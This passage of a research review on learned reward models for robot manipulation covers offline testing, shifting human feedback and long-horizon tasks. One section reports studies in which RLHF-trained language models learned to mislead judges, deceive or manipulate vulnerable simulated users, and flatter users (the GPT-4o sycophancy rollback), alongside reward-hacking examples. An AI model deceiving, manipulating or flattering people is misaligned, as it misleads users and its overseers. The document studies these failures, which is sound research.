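The policy can raise this total by reaching a state with high progress early and staying there. Suppose the arm holds a peg just above its hole, with progress at 0.9. Pushing the peg in raises progress by 0.1, while dropping it might lower progress by 0.7, so the push is worthwhile only if it works more than seven times in eight. The robot in the experiment learned to reach nearly finished states and stop. With the correct shaping and γ = 0.99, the policy loses 0.009 for each step it waits at 0.9, and it earns the extra 1 for finishing.

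Changing the formula cut success by more than half, yet an offline test of the reward model would have given the same score with either formula. Differences in the formula may also explain some of the scatter in other studies. Correlations between offline scores and learning are easiest to interpret when every reward model is used with the same formula, though that formula may still suit some models better than others.

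Comparing offline scores between papers is even less reliable. Liang and colleagues tested a later version of Robo-Dopamine on their own recordings and measured a ranking score of 0.45, below RoboReward 4B's 0.50. Under their benchmark's conditions, the model received neither a goal image nor a demonstration of the task, but in Tan and colleagues' experiments, adapting Robo-Dopamine to a demonstration was enough by itself to raise the success rate by 22 points.

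### Offline errors of policies

Some older evidence for offline testing on robots concerns policies and doesn't transfer directly to rewards. *Train Offline, Test Online* (Zhou, Dean and colleagues, 2023) introduced TOTO, a benchmark in which researchers train policies on a shared dataset and submit them to run on a shared Franka arm. The tasks are scooping and pouring, and the reward is the weight in grams of the material moved, which is a rare example of a ground-truth reward measurable outside simulation.

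Zhou and colleagues compared an imitation policy's predicted movements at four stages of training with those in 100 held-out recordings. As the prediction error fell, the real robot moved more weight. After too much training, the error rose again and the robot moved less. They recommend prediction error as a sanity check before a real test. Results from four versions of one policy could not support a much stronger recommendation.

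A low error on recorded data is weaker evidence for a reward model than for a policy. TOTO measures the error of the policy that will run on the robot, and nothing is optimised against that error after the test. A reward model is later used to train a policy, and that training will favour behaviour the model overrates.

TOTO also shows that the result of a real-robot test can depend on the measure used. In the scooping task, a policy that copies the most similar recorded example moved slightly more material per trial than the best imitation network (7.89 grams against 7.42), but it moved any material in only 64% of trials, against the network's 83%. A study's choice between these measures could therefore change how well offline scores correlate with real-robot results.

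Later work on policies has found offline measures much less dependable than TOTO's four data points suggest. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* computed 67 measures for each tested policy and compared them with success on the robot. None could compare policies that take ordinary images as input with policies that take three-dimensional point clouds. Among 21 saved policies from one family, tested on an insertion task, five measures passed, with correlations from −0.70 to −0.80. These five were so closely related that they were effectively one measure of how smoothly the policy moves. No measure predicted how often the robot would pick up the object, plausibly because a failed grasp begins at first contact, and replaying a recording can't reproduce how an object reacts to a different touch.

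## How live feedback changes the learner and the person giving it

A recording also can't reproduce how a person would react to different behaviour by the robot. When people give feedback throughout training, their judgements change the policy, and the policy's behaviour changes what they judge next:

1. The policy makes some attempts at the task.
2. A person watches some of them and judges them.
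3. An algorithm updates the reward model to fit the judgements.
4. The policy trains on the updated reward and starts to behave differently.
5. The person judges the new behaviour, and the process continues from step 3.

Three kinds of shift can occur as the loop runs. A situation shift is the distribution shift described earlier. A label shift is a change in how a person judges the same behaviour. A preference shift is a change in what the person wants.

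Label shifts and preference shifts can look identical in the data. One way to separate them is to ask the person, outside training, which of two finished results they prefer. If the answer stays the same while the scores change, only the labels have shifted. Feedback can also vary for reasons unrelated to the policy. Gao and colleagues note that a patient's satisfaction with a diabetes therapy may depend on how active the patient was that day.

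### Three rounds of feedback on the spoon task

Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts per round to put a spoon on a plate. A person always values a spoon on the plate at 1, a spoon hanging over the rim at 0.5 and a miss at 0. But the person scores each attempt relative to what the robot usually achieves, so the label is the attempt's value minus the average value in that round.

| Round | Missed | On the rim | On the plate | Average value | Label: missed | Label: rim | Label: plate |
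|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.40 | – |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.70 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0.95 | – | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The label for a spoon on the rim falls from +0.40 to −0.45, even though the person's preferences don't change. A reward model frozen after round 1 would favour the rim and have no data on the plate.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Over all 300 attempts, the average label is 0.16 for the rim and 0.12 for the plate, so a reward model fitted to the pooled labels would send the policy back to the rim. Yet in each of the two rounds that include both results, the plate scores exactly 0.5 higher than the rim. The plate's overall average is low because most of its labels come from round 3, when the person had come to expect it and rated it lower.

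Comparisons would avoid this error, since the person prefers the plate to the rim in every round, but they would not protect against a preference shift. If the person gets used to taking the spoon off the rim and comes to value that result at 0.9, the earlier labels and comparisons both describe a preference the person no longer has.

### Trainers who praise too much

The best early evidence on live feedback comes from people who trained simple agents by pressing keys. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a trainer watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It ignores later rewards because the method assumes the trainer has already considered each action's consequences. People take a fraction of a second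 to react, so the algorithm can spread each signal over several recent actions.

Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents were clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. A comparable method that learned from the game score needed 120 games to reach 50 lines per game, though other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, which would make human reward "a moving target", but they didn't test this.

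In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) later examined what happens when an agent does add up future human reward. They first looked at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents and found that 45 had given more positive reward than negative, while the other had given equal amounts. Even the trainers of very bad Tetris agents gave them mostly positive reward.

This habit is harmless if the agent considers only the next reward. But suppose the agent also values later rewards, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. If the arm can carry the spoon in circles and the trainer's encouragement averages 0.5 per step, circling forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. Putting the spoon on the plate ends the attempt and the praise, so circling is the better choice unless the trainer rewards the placement with more than 50. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit.

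In one test, agents learned from the frozen reward models of 19 people who had trained an agent to drive a simulated car up a hill. With a discount factor of γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. These agents collected more predicted human reward than agents with γ = 0, which is reward hacking. However, the people had trained an agent that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have behaved differently with one that also maximized future reward.

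Knox and Stone therefore repeated the test live. They randomly assigned each trainer a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 and had them teach a simulated robot the way through a grid of 30 squares. The reward model and the robot's plan changed continually as the trainer pressed keys. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained.

The trainers adapted their feedback. Everyone who taught a robot with γ = 0 gave mostly positive reward, while most who taught one with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to reward and that only punishment worked. Trainers were assigned at random, so the difference in feedback probably came from the robots' behaviour. A fixed dataset recorded with one kind of learner would not capture this adaptation.

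Adapting wasn't enough, though. Far-sighted robots still reached the goal much less often, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained a positive circuit.

Changing the task worked better. In a new experiment with 107 trainers, the robot returned to the start after reaching the goal and the task continued, so it could keep earning reward. Performance was then similar for every γ below 1. Far-sighted learning also had an advantage when Knox and Stone blocked the usual route after training. Of the 19 successfully trained robots with γ = 0.99, 9 found another way to the goal, while none with γ of 0 or 0.7 did. The same human habit can therefore ruin training or do little harm, depending on how the algorithm uses the reward and whether the task continues after success.

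### Feedback that depends on the current policy

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested directly for label shift in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. A bad dog walked through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. Participants rated every step on a scale from −50 to 50.

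The dog didn't learn. It followed one of the three scripts for two episodes and then always followed the "alright" script in the third. The researchers compared ratings of the first step in the third episode, which was the same for everyone.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the step when it improved on what the dog had done before and punished it otherwise. If a dataset had equal numbers of ratings from the "bad" and "good" groups, the average rating would be −0.5, and the step would look neutral even if hardly anyone thought it was.

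MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

*Q* is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy π, and *V* is the expected return if it follows π from the start. The labels in the spoon example work similarly. When a policy always chooses the same action, *Q* and *V* are equal for that action, so the advantage (*Q* − *V*) is zero and praise for the action should fade.

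The experiment only partly supports this model. An "alright" dog that keeps behaving as before has an advantage of zero, but people rated it −18.3. They may have been punishing the lack of progress. The ratings for the "alright" and "good" groups also didn't differ significantly. The experiment therefore shows that the policy affects the sign of the feedback, but not that people follow the formula.

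If they did follow it, comparing two actions in the same state would cancel *V* and leave only the difference in *Q*. *V* would still affect comparisons between clips that begin in different states, because its value differs between those states. This matters for robot preferences, since the two clips in a pair often show different stages of a task.

MacGlashan and colleagues built the COACH algorithm on this idea. It uses each feedback signal to make recent actions more or less likely, without fitting a reward model. They tried it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which used camera images to choose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers taught it five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler ones.

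The researchers also constructed an example to show why TAMER forgets. They trained the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, then trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it drove off. TAMER had used the single, weaker reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying still, whereas COACH makes an action more likely after any positive feedback.

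This demonstration used one expert trainer and did not compare users. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether people comment on the action, give a conventional reward or give advantage-like feedback. They proved that a modified version converges for all three types of feedback.

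Designers can also let the rating scale change. Kharyal and colleagues justify the changing grades in their simulated online experiments by citing "response shift and recalibration", terms for people adjusting their internal standards over time. But their method still needs attempts in a higher grade to be better than those in a lower one. Mixing ratings from before and after a change in standards can break that order.

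### Trainers who stop or take over

People often give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the cause could be fatigue or policy-dependent feedback, in which an action no longer seems worth praising once the learner has learned it. A mistake late in training would help distinguish the two, because an attentive trainer should react to it and a tired one may not. Fatigue alone can't explain why the same step received positive ratings in one group and negative ratings in another.

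A trainer may also stop giving feedback because the result seems good enough. In the Tetris experiment, most people gave no more feedback after the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better. Knox and Stone designed TAMER not to update its model when there is no signal, since the trainer may be distracted or have left. A dataset that records silence as a reward of zero doesn't distinguish missing feedback from neutral feedback, and can teach the model that good behaviour is neutral.

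Fatigue depends on the task and the form of feedback. Raters in the study by Kharyal and colleagues reported a low mental workload, but they were judging recordings. Someone supervising a physical robot arm also has to watch for danger, reset objects and decide when to step in.

Interventions create a different gap in the data. Suppose a person takes hold of a robot's arm whenever the spoon starts to slip. The recordings then contain many slips but few drops, and some slips end with the spoon on the plate because the person helped. A reward model trained on whole attempts could learn that slipping is compatible with success. If the policy later runs alone, it will drop the spoon in situations where the person used to prevent it.

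*Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) scores a deployed policy by its task reward minus a penalty for each decision that departs from what a supervising expert would do. The method tries out several trained policies and increasingly selects those with high scores. On simulated walking and traffic-light tasks, it found the best candidate in about 100 trials.

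Scoring each policy in the situations it creates itself addresses one weakness of offline testing. The paper also argues that some preferences become available only in use, such as whether a particular passenger wants a self-driving car to be fast or comfortable. But the formula represents the expert as a fixed rule that maps each situation to an action, so it can't represent a supervisor who comes to trust the policy and intervenes less, or one who grows nervous after a near miss.

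### Answers that become harder to judge

A policy can also move towards behaviour that people misjudge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this in two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and gave 10 students with Python experience ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write and run their own tests. The judges saw outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which, and nobody saw the same question twice. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

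| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

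The models' correctness barely improved. The judges used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. In each setting, at least 71% of judges made more errors on the trained model's outputs. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a judge wrote.

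Wen and colleagues attribute this to ordinary RLHF, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

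Even setting aside the claim about ordinary RLHF, the study is some evidence that a policy trained on a faulty reward can produce errors that people find harder to detect. The programming reward was weak by design, because a program needed to pass only two easy tests. The study can't show how often this happens in well-run training, and the failed replication covers only one setting.

The experiment also did not run the whole feedback loop, since the training rewards were fixed in advance and the judges' verdicts were never fed back to the model. The judges' standards may not have changed. The policy had moved to outputs on which the same standards worked less well, which is a situation shift. A reward benchmark or an estimate of human accuracy based on the original model's answers would miss this shift.

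### Preferences that a policy can influence

In the spoon example, the person's values stayed fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models a person whose reward function can change during the task, partly because of what the AI does.

This makes the goal itself unclear. Suppose careful placement puts the spoon on the plate in 80% of attempts, for an average value of 0.8, while leaving it on the rim always works and is worth 0.5. After five attempts that end on the rim, the person gets used to that result and values it at 0.9 from then on. Over 100 attempts, careful placement earns 80, while leaving the spoon on the rim earns 5 × 0.5 + 95 × 0.9 = 88. A policy that maximises the person's reported satisfaction will therefore lower the person's standards.

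The rim policy is clearly worse by the person's original values, which score it at only 50, but better by their later values, which score it at 90. Measuring regret therefore requires choosing between the person's values before training and those after it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too averse to risk. Forbidding all influence is also unsatisfactory, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, such as learning what a robot can do.

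*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly trained a language model on simulated users' feedback on its replies. The model reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users where this earned approval. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, it learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

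Such selective behaviour is easy to miss offline. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a test with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including none of them. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they backfired and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what the feedback rewards and what a model can learn from it, but not how often real people would respond in the same way.

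### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, so OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on the release specifically measured sycophancy. In a live comparison, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the new version on the basis of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

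The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's explanation is that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the live comparison did not guard against this because it too measured whether users liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them.

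The case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, since OpenAI changed several things at once, and it doesn't show live labels failing to correct a model over many rounds. But the testers' unease provided information that the offline scores and the user comparison did not. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy evaluations and give more weight to such qualitative judgements, even when the numbers looked good.

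### When the loop corrects errors

The main argument for live feedback is that people can respond to mistakes nobody anticipated, as the Atari results of Ibarz and colleagues suggest. It can also help when people change how they judge the same behaviour over time. For example, praising a learner when it first gets a spoon onto the rim, then criticising the same result later, guides it towards the plate, as long as the algorithm doesn't treat the early praise as a permanent value.

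More labels can correct an error only if people judge the new behaviour correctly more often than not. Suppose 101 people independently compare a good attempt with a deceptive one. If each has a 60% chance of choosing the good attempt, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. In one of the question-answering settings of Wen and colleagues, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained, so adding judges under the same conditions would probably have made a wrong majority verdict more likely. Giving judges more time, a second camera or a way to check the result could help in such cases.

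People also have to see the behaviour that needs a label. Knox and Stone encountered this problem when they replaced their planning method with one that mostly updated squares near the robot. Because trainers gave mostly positive reward, the robot rated familiar squares above unvisited ones and kept returning to them. The trainers then had no chance to reward the squares near the goal. The median number of steps before the robot first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250, although the task and the form of feedback were the same.

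Well-intentioned feedback can have a similar effect. The annotators in the Atari study tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Their labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore. Demonstrations gave more consistent guidance because they included the later parts of the task, which the agent had not reached by itself.

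A preference shift is the hardest case for live feedback to correct, because the person now approves of the behaviour. If the robot has led its owner to accept a spoon on the rim, the owner will approve of it in new labels too. A fixed dataset has an advantage here because labels from before training record the earlier standard. Asking the same person to judge some of the old recordings again can reveal that their standard has changed, but they still have to decide which standard to keep.

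## Reward models for long robot tasks

Judging a recording again takes seconds when the task is short, such as putting a spoon on a plate. A robot assembling a cardboard box may work for ten minutes, so a single verdict covers many stages. In such a long-horizon task, an early error affects every later stage.

If a robot completes each of ten independent stages 95% of the time, it completes all ten in about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰). At 70% per stage, it completes all ten in only about 3% of attempts, so a reward for final success gives the learning algorithm very little information. The reward model's errors compound in the same way. If it classifies each stage correctly 95% of the time, it misclassifies at least one of the ten in about 40% of attempts.

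A failure label on a long attempt doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. When the robot completes 95% of stages, the average failed attempt contains about four correct stages before the first error, and the label counts against all of them.

Progress labels are often based on elapsed time, which also gets less reliable as tasks get longer, because people pause, retry and do steps in different orders. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fully flattened T-shirt can get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how the rest of the demonstration went.

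### Two rewards for one drawer

Suppose a robot must open a drawer, put a block inside and close the drawer. One reward scores the latest movement completed: 0.33 for opening, 0.67 for placing the block and 1 for closing. A second reward gives the same scores, except that closing scores 1 only if the block is inside. Closing the drawer without the block undoes the opening, so the score returns to 0.

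| Attempt | Moment | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstration | Drawer opened | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Successful demonstration | Block placed inside | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Successful demonstration | Drawer closed | 1 | 1 |
| Failed attempt | Drawer opened | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Failed attempt | Drawer closed, still empty | 1 | 0 |

The two rewards are identical on every successful demonstration, so no offline test on such demonstrations can distinguish them, however many there are. Suppose the policy opens and closes the drawer reliably but places the block only half the time, and its reward is the score at the end. Under the second reward, trying to place the block earns at least 0.5 on average and skipping it earns 0. Under the first, skipping the block earns 1 every time, and sooner, so a policy that optimises this reward will learn to close an empty drawer.

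A closed drawer looks the same whether it is full or empty, so better image recognition may not fix this. The reward model needs either a view of the block somewhere else or a memory of what happened earlier.

### Stage labels for T-shirts and dishes

SARM bases its progress labels on stages. Annotators watch each demonstration and mark where every stage starts and ends. If stage *k* takes up an average share ᾱₖ of a demonstration, a frame that lies a fraction τ of the way through that stage gets the label

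$$y=\bar\alpha_1+\dots+\bar\alpha_{k-1}+\bar\alpha_k\,\tau.$$

Suppose one demonstration of a three-stage drawer task takes 10 seconds per stage, and another takes 10, 40 and 10 seconds because the block slips. If labels are based on elapsed time, the end of the first stage, when the drawer is fully open, is labeled 0.33 in the first demonstration and 0.17 in the second. Stage-based labels use each stage's average share of the total time, here 25%, 50% and 25%, so the same moment is labeled 0.25 in both. Within a stage, the labels still increase in proportion to elapsed time.

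For T-shirt folding, the researchers used 500 demonstrations, each divided into five stages, and 200 others, each divided into eight. With either division, a flattened shirt has a progress value of 0.35. One network predicts the current stage, and a second predicts the progress within it. The other task was to move dishes from a rack to a table, sometimes passing a dish from one arm to the other.

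The strongest competing model was ReWiND, a 2025 reward model that labels progress by elapsed time. Like Robometer, ReWiND and SARM also train on recordings that run partly backwards. The researchers tested the models on held-out demonstrations and on 36 rollouts by real policies for each task, split equally among successful, partly successful and failed ones.

| Model | T-shirt: error on demonstrations | T-shirt: rollouts classified correctly | Dishes: error on demonstrations | Dishes: rollouts classified correctly |
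|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 0.009 | 35 of 36 | 0.013 | 30 of 36 |
| SARM without reversed frames | 0.008 | 30 of 36 | 0.013 | 27 of 36 |
| ReWiND | 0.019 | 27 of 36 | 0.018 | 28 of 36 |

Removing the reversed frames did not reduce accuracy on demonstrations, where progress almost never goes backwards, but it made the model overestimate progress in real rollouts. Comparing the two versions only by demonstration error would have given no reason to keep the reversed frames. The rollout test was somewhat lenient, though, because the researchers set the boundary between partial success and failure at the median score, which takes advantage of the two groups being the same size.

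In a failed rollout similar to the empty drawer example, the robot crumpled a nearly folded shirt and then put it in the corner where folded shirts belong. ReWiND gave this ending a high score, while SARM's estimates stayed reasonable throughout. But SARM receives only the first frame and roughly the last eight seconds. This is usually enough to judge a shirt, whose shape shows what the robot has done to it, but not a drawer that the robot filled a minute ago.

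The researchers then used the rewards to train policies on 200 hours of T-shirt demonstrations. The policies learned to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on short segments that the reward model predicted had advanced the task and no weight on segments where progress fell.

| Demonstrations used | Success from a flat shirt | Success from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All, with equal weight | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
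| Only those shorter than two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All, weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The last two rows differ only in the reward model, so they are good evidence that reward quality matters for this use, although 12 trials per condition leave the size of the effect uncertain. They don't test live learning, because the policy only imitated actions that people had already performed and so had little opportunity to reach situations that the reward overrates. SARM's one reinforcement-learning experiment used a simulated arm that picks up a cube, a task with two stages. The study therefore doesn't show how reliable the reward remains when a policy optimises it on a long task.

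*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that covers ten real-robot tasks. The model replaces task-specific stages with 21 general movements, such as pouring and pulling. The researchers tested it on held-out demonstrations of all ten tasks and on policy rollouts for two of them. For live learning, people labelled about 100 rollouts by the first policy, and the researchers used these labels to update the reward model once. The policy then improved from its own attempts without further human labels. Success rose from 58% to 100% at folding shorts and from 50% to 90% at cleaning a whiteboard.

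These gains make serious reward hacking on the two tasks unlikely. Training also used a reward for the outcome of each whole attempt, which limits what a policy can gain from a wrong progress score. However, SARM2 returns to elapsed time as the training label and uses the current movement as an input instead, so a low error on demonstrations may partly reflect how well the model predicts elapsed time. The reward is updated once and then frozen, so detecting any new errors on the improved policy's behaviour would require new labels.

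### Teaching a reward the order of stages

In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) start with the empty-drawer problem. Their reward model includes a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier frames, so the score can depend on events that the current image doesn't show. They call the goal causal consistency, meaning that the reward credits progress only when the earlier steps it depends on have happened.

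Successful demonstrations contain no examples of skipped steps, so the researchers create them with software that cuts a demonstration into segments and swaps two neighbouring ones. In the drawer task, the edited video might show the drawer opening and closing before the block goes in. Frames before the swap keep their progress labels, and all later frames get 0.

For the test on fixed data, the researchers paired 180 unseen demonstrations with copies whose segments were out of order.

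| Measure | ReWiND | RoboLongR |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the correct order scored higher | 55% | 90% |
| Average score lost when segments are out of order | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Average score lost when the recording runs partly backwards | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Progress error on correct demonstrations | 0.021 | 0.023 |

On the usual test, progress error on correct demonstrations, the model that can barely detect whether the steps are in order scores slightly better. ReWiND learned to detect lost progress by training on reversed recordings, but this didn't help it detect skipped steps.

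RoboLongR may have learned to detect the cuts in an edited video rather than the order of events. To test this, the researchers replaced a segment with the same stage from another demonstration, which also leaves cuts but keeps the order. RoboLongR's average score fell by only 0.05. This control addresses much of the concern, though the researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of cut don't match exactly. The shuffled videos also aren't real robot mistakes.

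The researchers next tested online learning on 18 simulated tasks left out of the reward's initial training. Imitating 20 demonstrations per task gave an average success rate of 7.8%. Further training with a reward only for final success gave 6.8%, consistent with the expectation that such a reward comes too rarely to help. Training with ReWiND's reward instead raised the rate to 22.6%, and RoboLongR's raised it to 31.8%. RoboLongR led ReWiND by 14.2 points on the nine tasks with a strict order, such as emptying a dishwasher, and by 4.2 points on the nine where the order is mostly free, such as setting a table. Removing only the shuffled demonstrations lowered RoboLongR's success rate to 24.3%, so they account for most of its lead.

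On a real Franka arm, each method used the same ten demonstrations per task to adapt the reward and start training the policy. The policies then learned from up to 120 attempts per task. One person judged videos of the final trials without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Task | ReWiND | RoboLongR |
|---|---|---|
| Store an object in a drawer | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Fetch a tool and wipe a board | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
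| Stack three cups and put them in a basket | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Build an arch from two supports and a top | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total | 10 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

RoboLongR also corrects its reward during policy learning, whereas ReWiND's reward stayed fixed. When RoboLongR fails a task three times in a row with a score above 0.65 each time, it lowers the reward for everything in those three attempts. In simulation, RoboLongR did 3.4 points worse without these corrections. Nobody measured their effect on the real arm, so the 13 additional successes there can't all be credited to better modeling of order.

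The researchers also compared the two rewards on separate recordings of valid and failed attempts. ReWiND gave substantial scores to both kinds. RoboLongR separated them clearly for the drawer, the cups and the arch. For the board, its score for the failed attempt rose towards the end, as the scene came to resemble a wiped board, but stayed below its score for the valid attempt. The comparison consists of example curves, so it doesn't show how often RoboLongR detects a real skipped step.

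The researchers acknowledge two further weaknesses in the method. Shuffling can teach the model to penalise a different but valid order, or a recovery from a mistake. The policy also receives the progress score at every step, with no bonus for finishing, so it can get more reward by holding the drawer almost shut than by closing it, as in Knox and Stone's positive circuits. The real policies often did finish, perhaps because they started from demonstrations and trained only briefly, but longer training could favour waiting.

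### Learning from outcomes and corrections

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses a large number of attempts instead of stage labels. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step gets a reward of −1 except the last, which gets 0 for success or a large penalty for failure. A network called a value function learns to predict the total remaining reward from camera images. For a successful attempt, that total is minus the number of steps left. If attempts with a torn box usually fail, images of torn boxes get a low value, even though nobody marked when the box tore.

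The policy learns from changes in this value. Suppose the network predicts 3,000 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 2,920. The robot has done 80 steps' worth of work in 50, so the advantage of those actions is +30. If the second prediction is 2,990, the advantage is −40. During training, the policy receives a text label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot is deployed, the policy always receives the positive label.

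An expert can also take over when the robot goes wrong, and the method treats every corrective action as good, which helps the policy learn to recover. But as with the slipping spoon, attempts that succeed after a rescue may cause the value function to overrate the moments before it.

The tasks included folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, with time limits between 200 and 600 seconds. The final policy completed more than twice as many espressos and difficult laundry items per hour as a version trained only on demonstrations for the task, and it failed about half as often. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round and had doubled by the end of the second, so stopping after one round would have been misleading. T-shirt folding improved without any corrections, which shows that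 the expert's help wasn't responsible for all the gains.

Amin and colleagues tested live learning in batches, retraining the value function after each one. They show the value function's output on example attempts but don't report its accuracy on labelled recordings or compare it with a better or worse one. The experiments therefore can't show how accurate a value function has to be. They again show that how a policy uses the learned scores matters a great deal. On T-shirts and shorts, two standard training methods given the same robot data achieved far lower throughput than theirs.

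### Preferences about one quality at a time

It can be hard to choose the better of two long attempts at a task. In one attempt at serving toast, the robot uses a spatula but drops the toast, and in another it delivers the toast with its bare gripper, which is unhygienic. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people give a separate preference for each quality, such as speed, hygiene or the placement of a cup. The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula with the name of the quality as an extra input. The policy learns which behaviour goes with which scores, and when the robot is used, the policy is given high scores for the qualities that matter.

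Rewards learned from separate preferences led to an average success rate of 75% across four real tasks, with 20 trials per method on each. The best alternative, which imitates demonstrations and successful rollouts, averaged 37%. Rewards learned from overall preferences led to 33%, or 34% when annotators gave many more comparisons to make up for having only one label per pair, so the number of labels is unlikely to explain the gap. One task was to put a cube in a particular bowl, and annotators can't indicate which bowl is wanted with an overall preference. Without that task, the averages are 73% for separate preferences and 40% for the imitation method, so the advantage doesn't depend on it.

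As the policy improved, annotators judging folded shorts shifted their attention from whether each fold happened at all to wrinkles and alignment. With a single overall score, such a shift could make old and new labels conflict. Judging each quality separately avoids some of these conflicts, because a judgement about whether the first fold succeeded remains valid after people start to care about wrinkles. It doesn't help if people become stricter about the same quality.

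Torne and colleagues tested the method online, in repeated rounds of attempts, labeling and training. They provided little evidence about the reward itself. In one recording of a robot setting a table, the scores for separate qualities rose when the robot placed the corresponding items, while the overall-preference reward jumped near the end, when nothing important was happening. The researchers selected a reward model by its accuracy on held-out preferences but did not report that accuracy, so readers can't tell whether higher accuracy was associated with better policies.

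In a simulated task, they also averaged the scores for the separate qualities and weighted the actions that the policy imitates by this average. This policy succeeded in 18% of attempts, compared with 84% for the full method. Here too, a useful reward model could have looked useless because of how the policy learned from it.

### Detecting failure over thousands of steps

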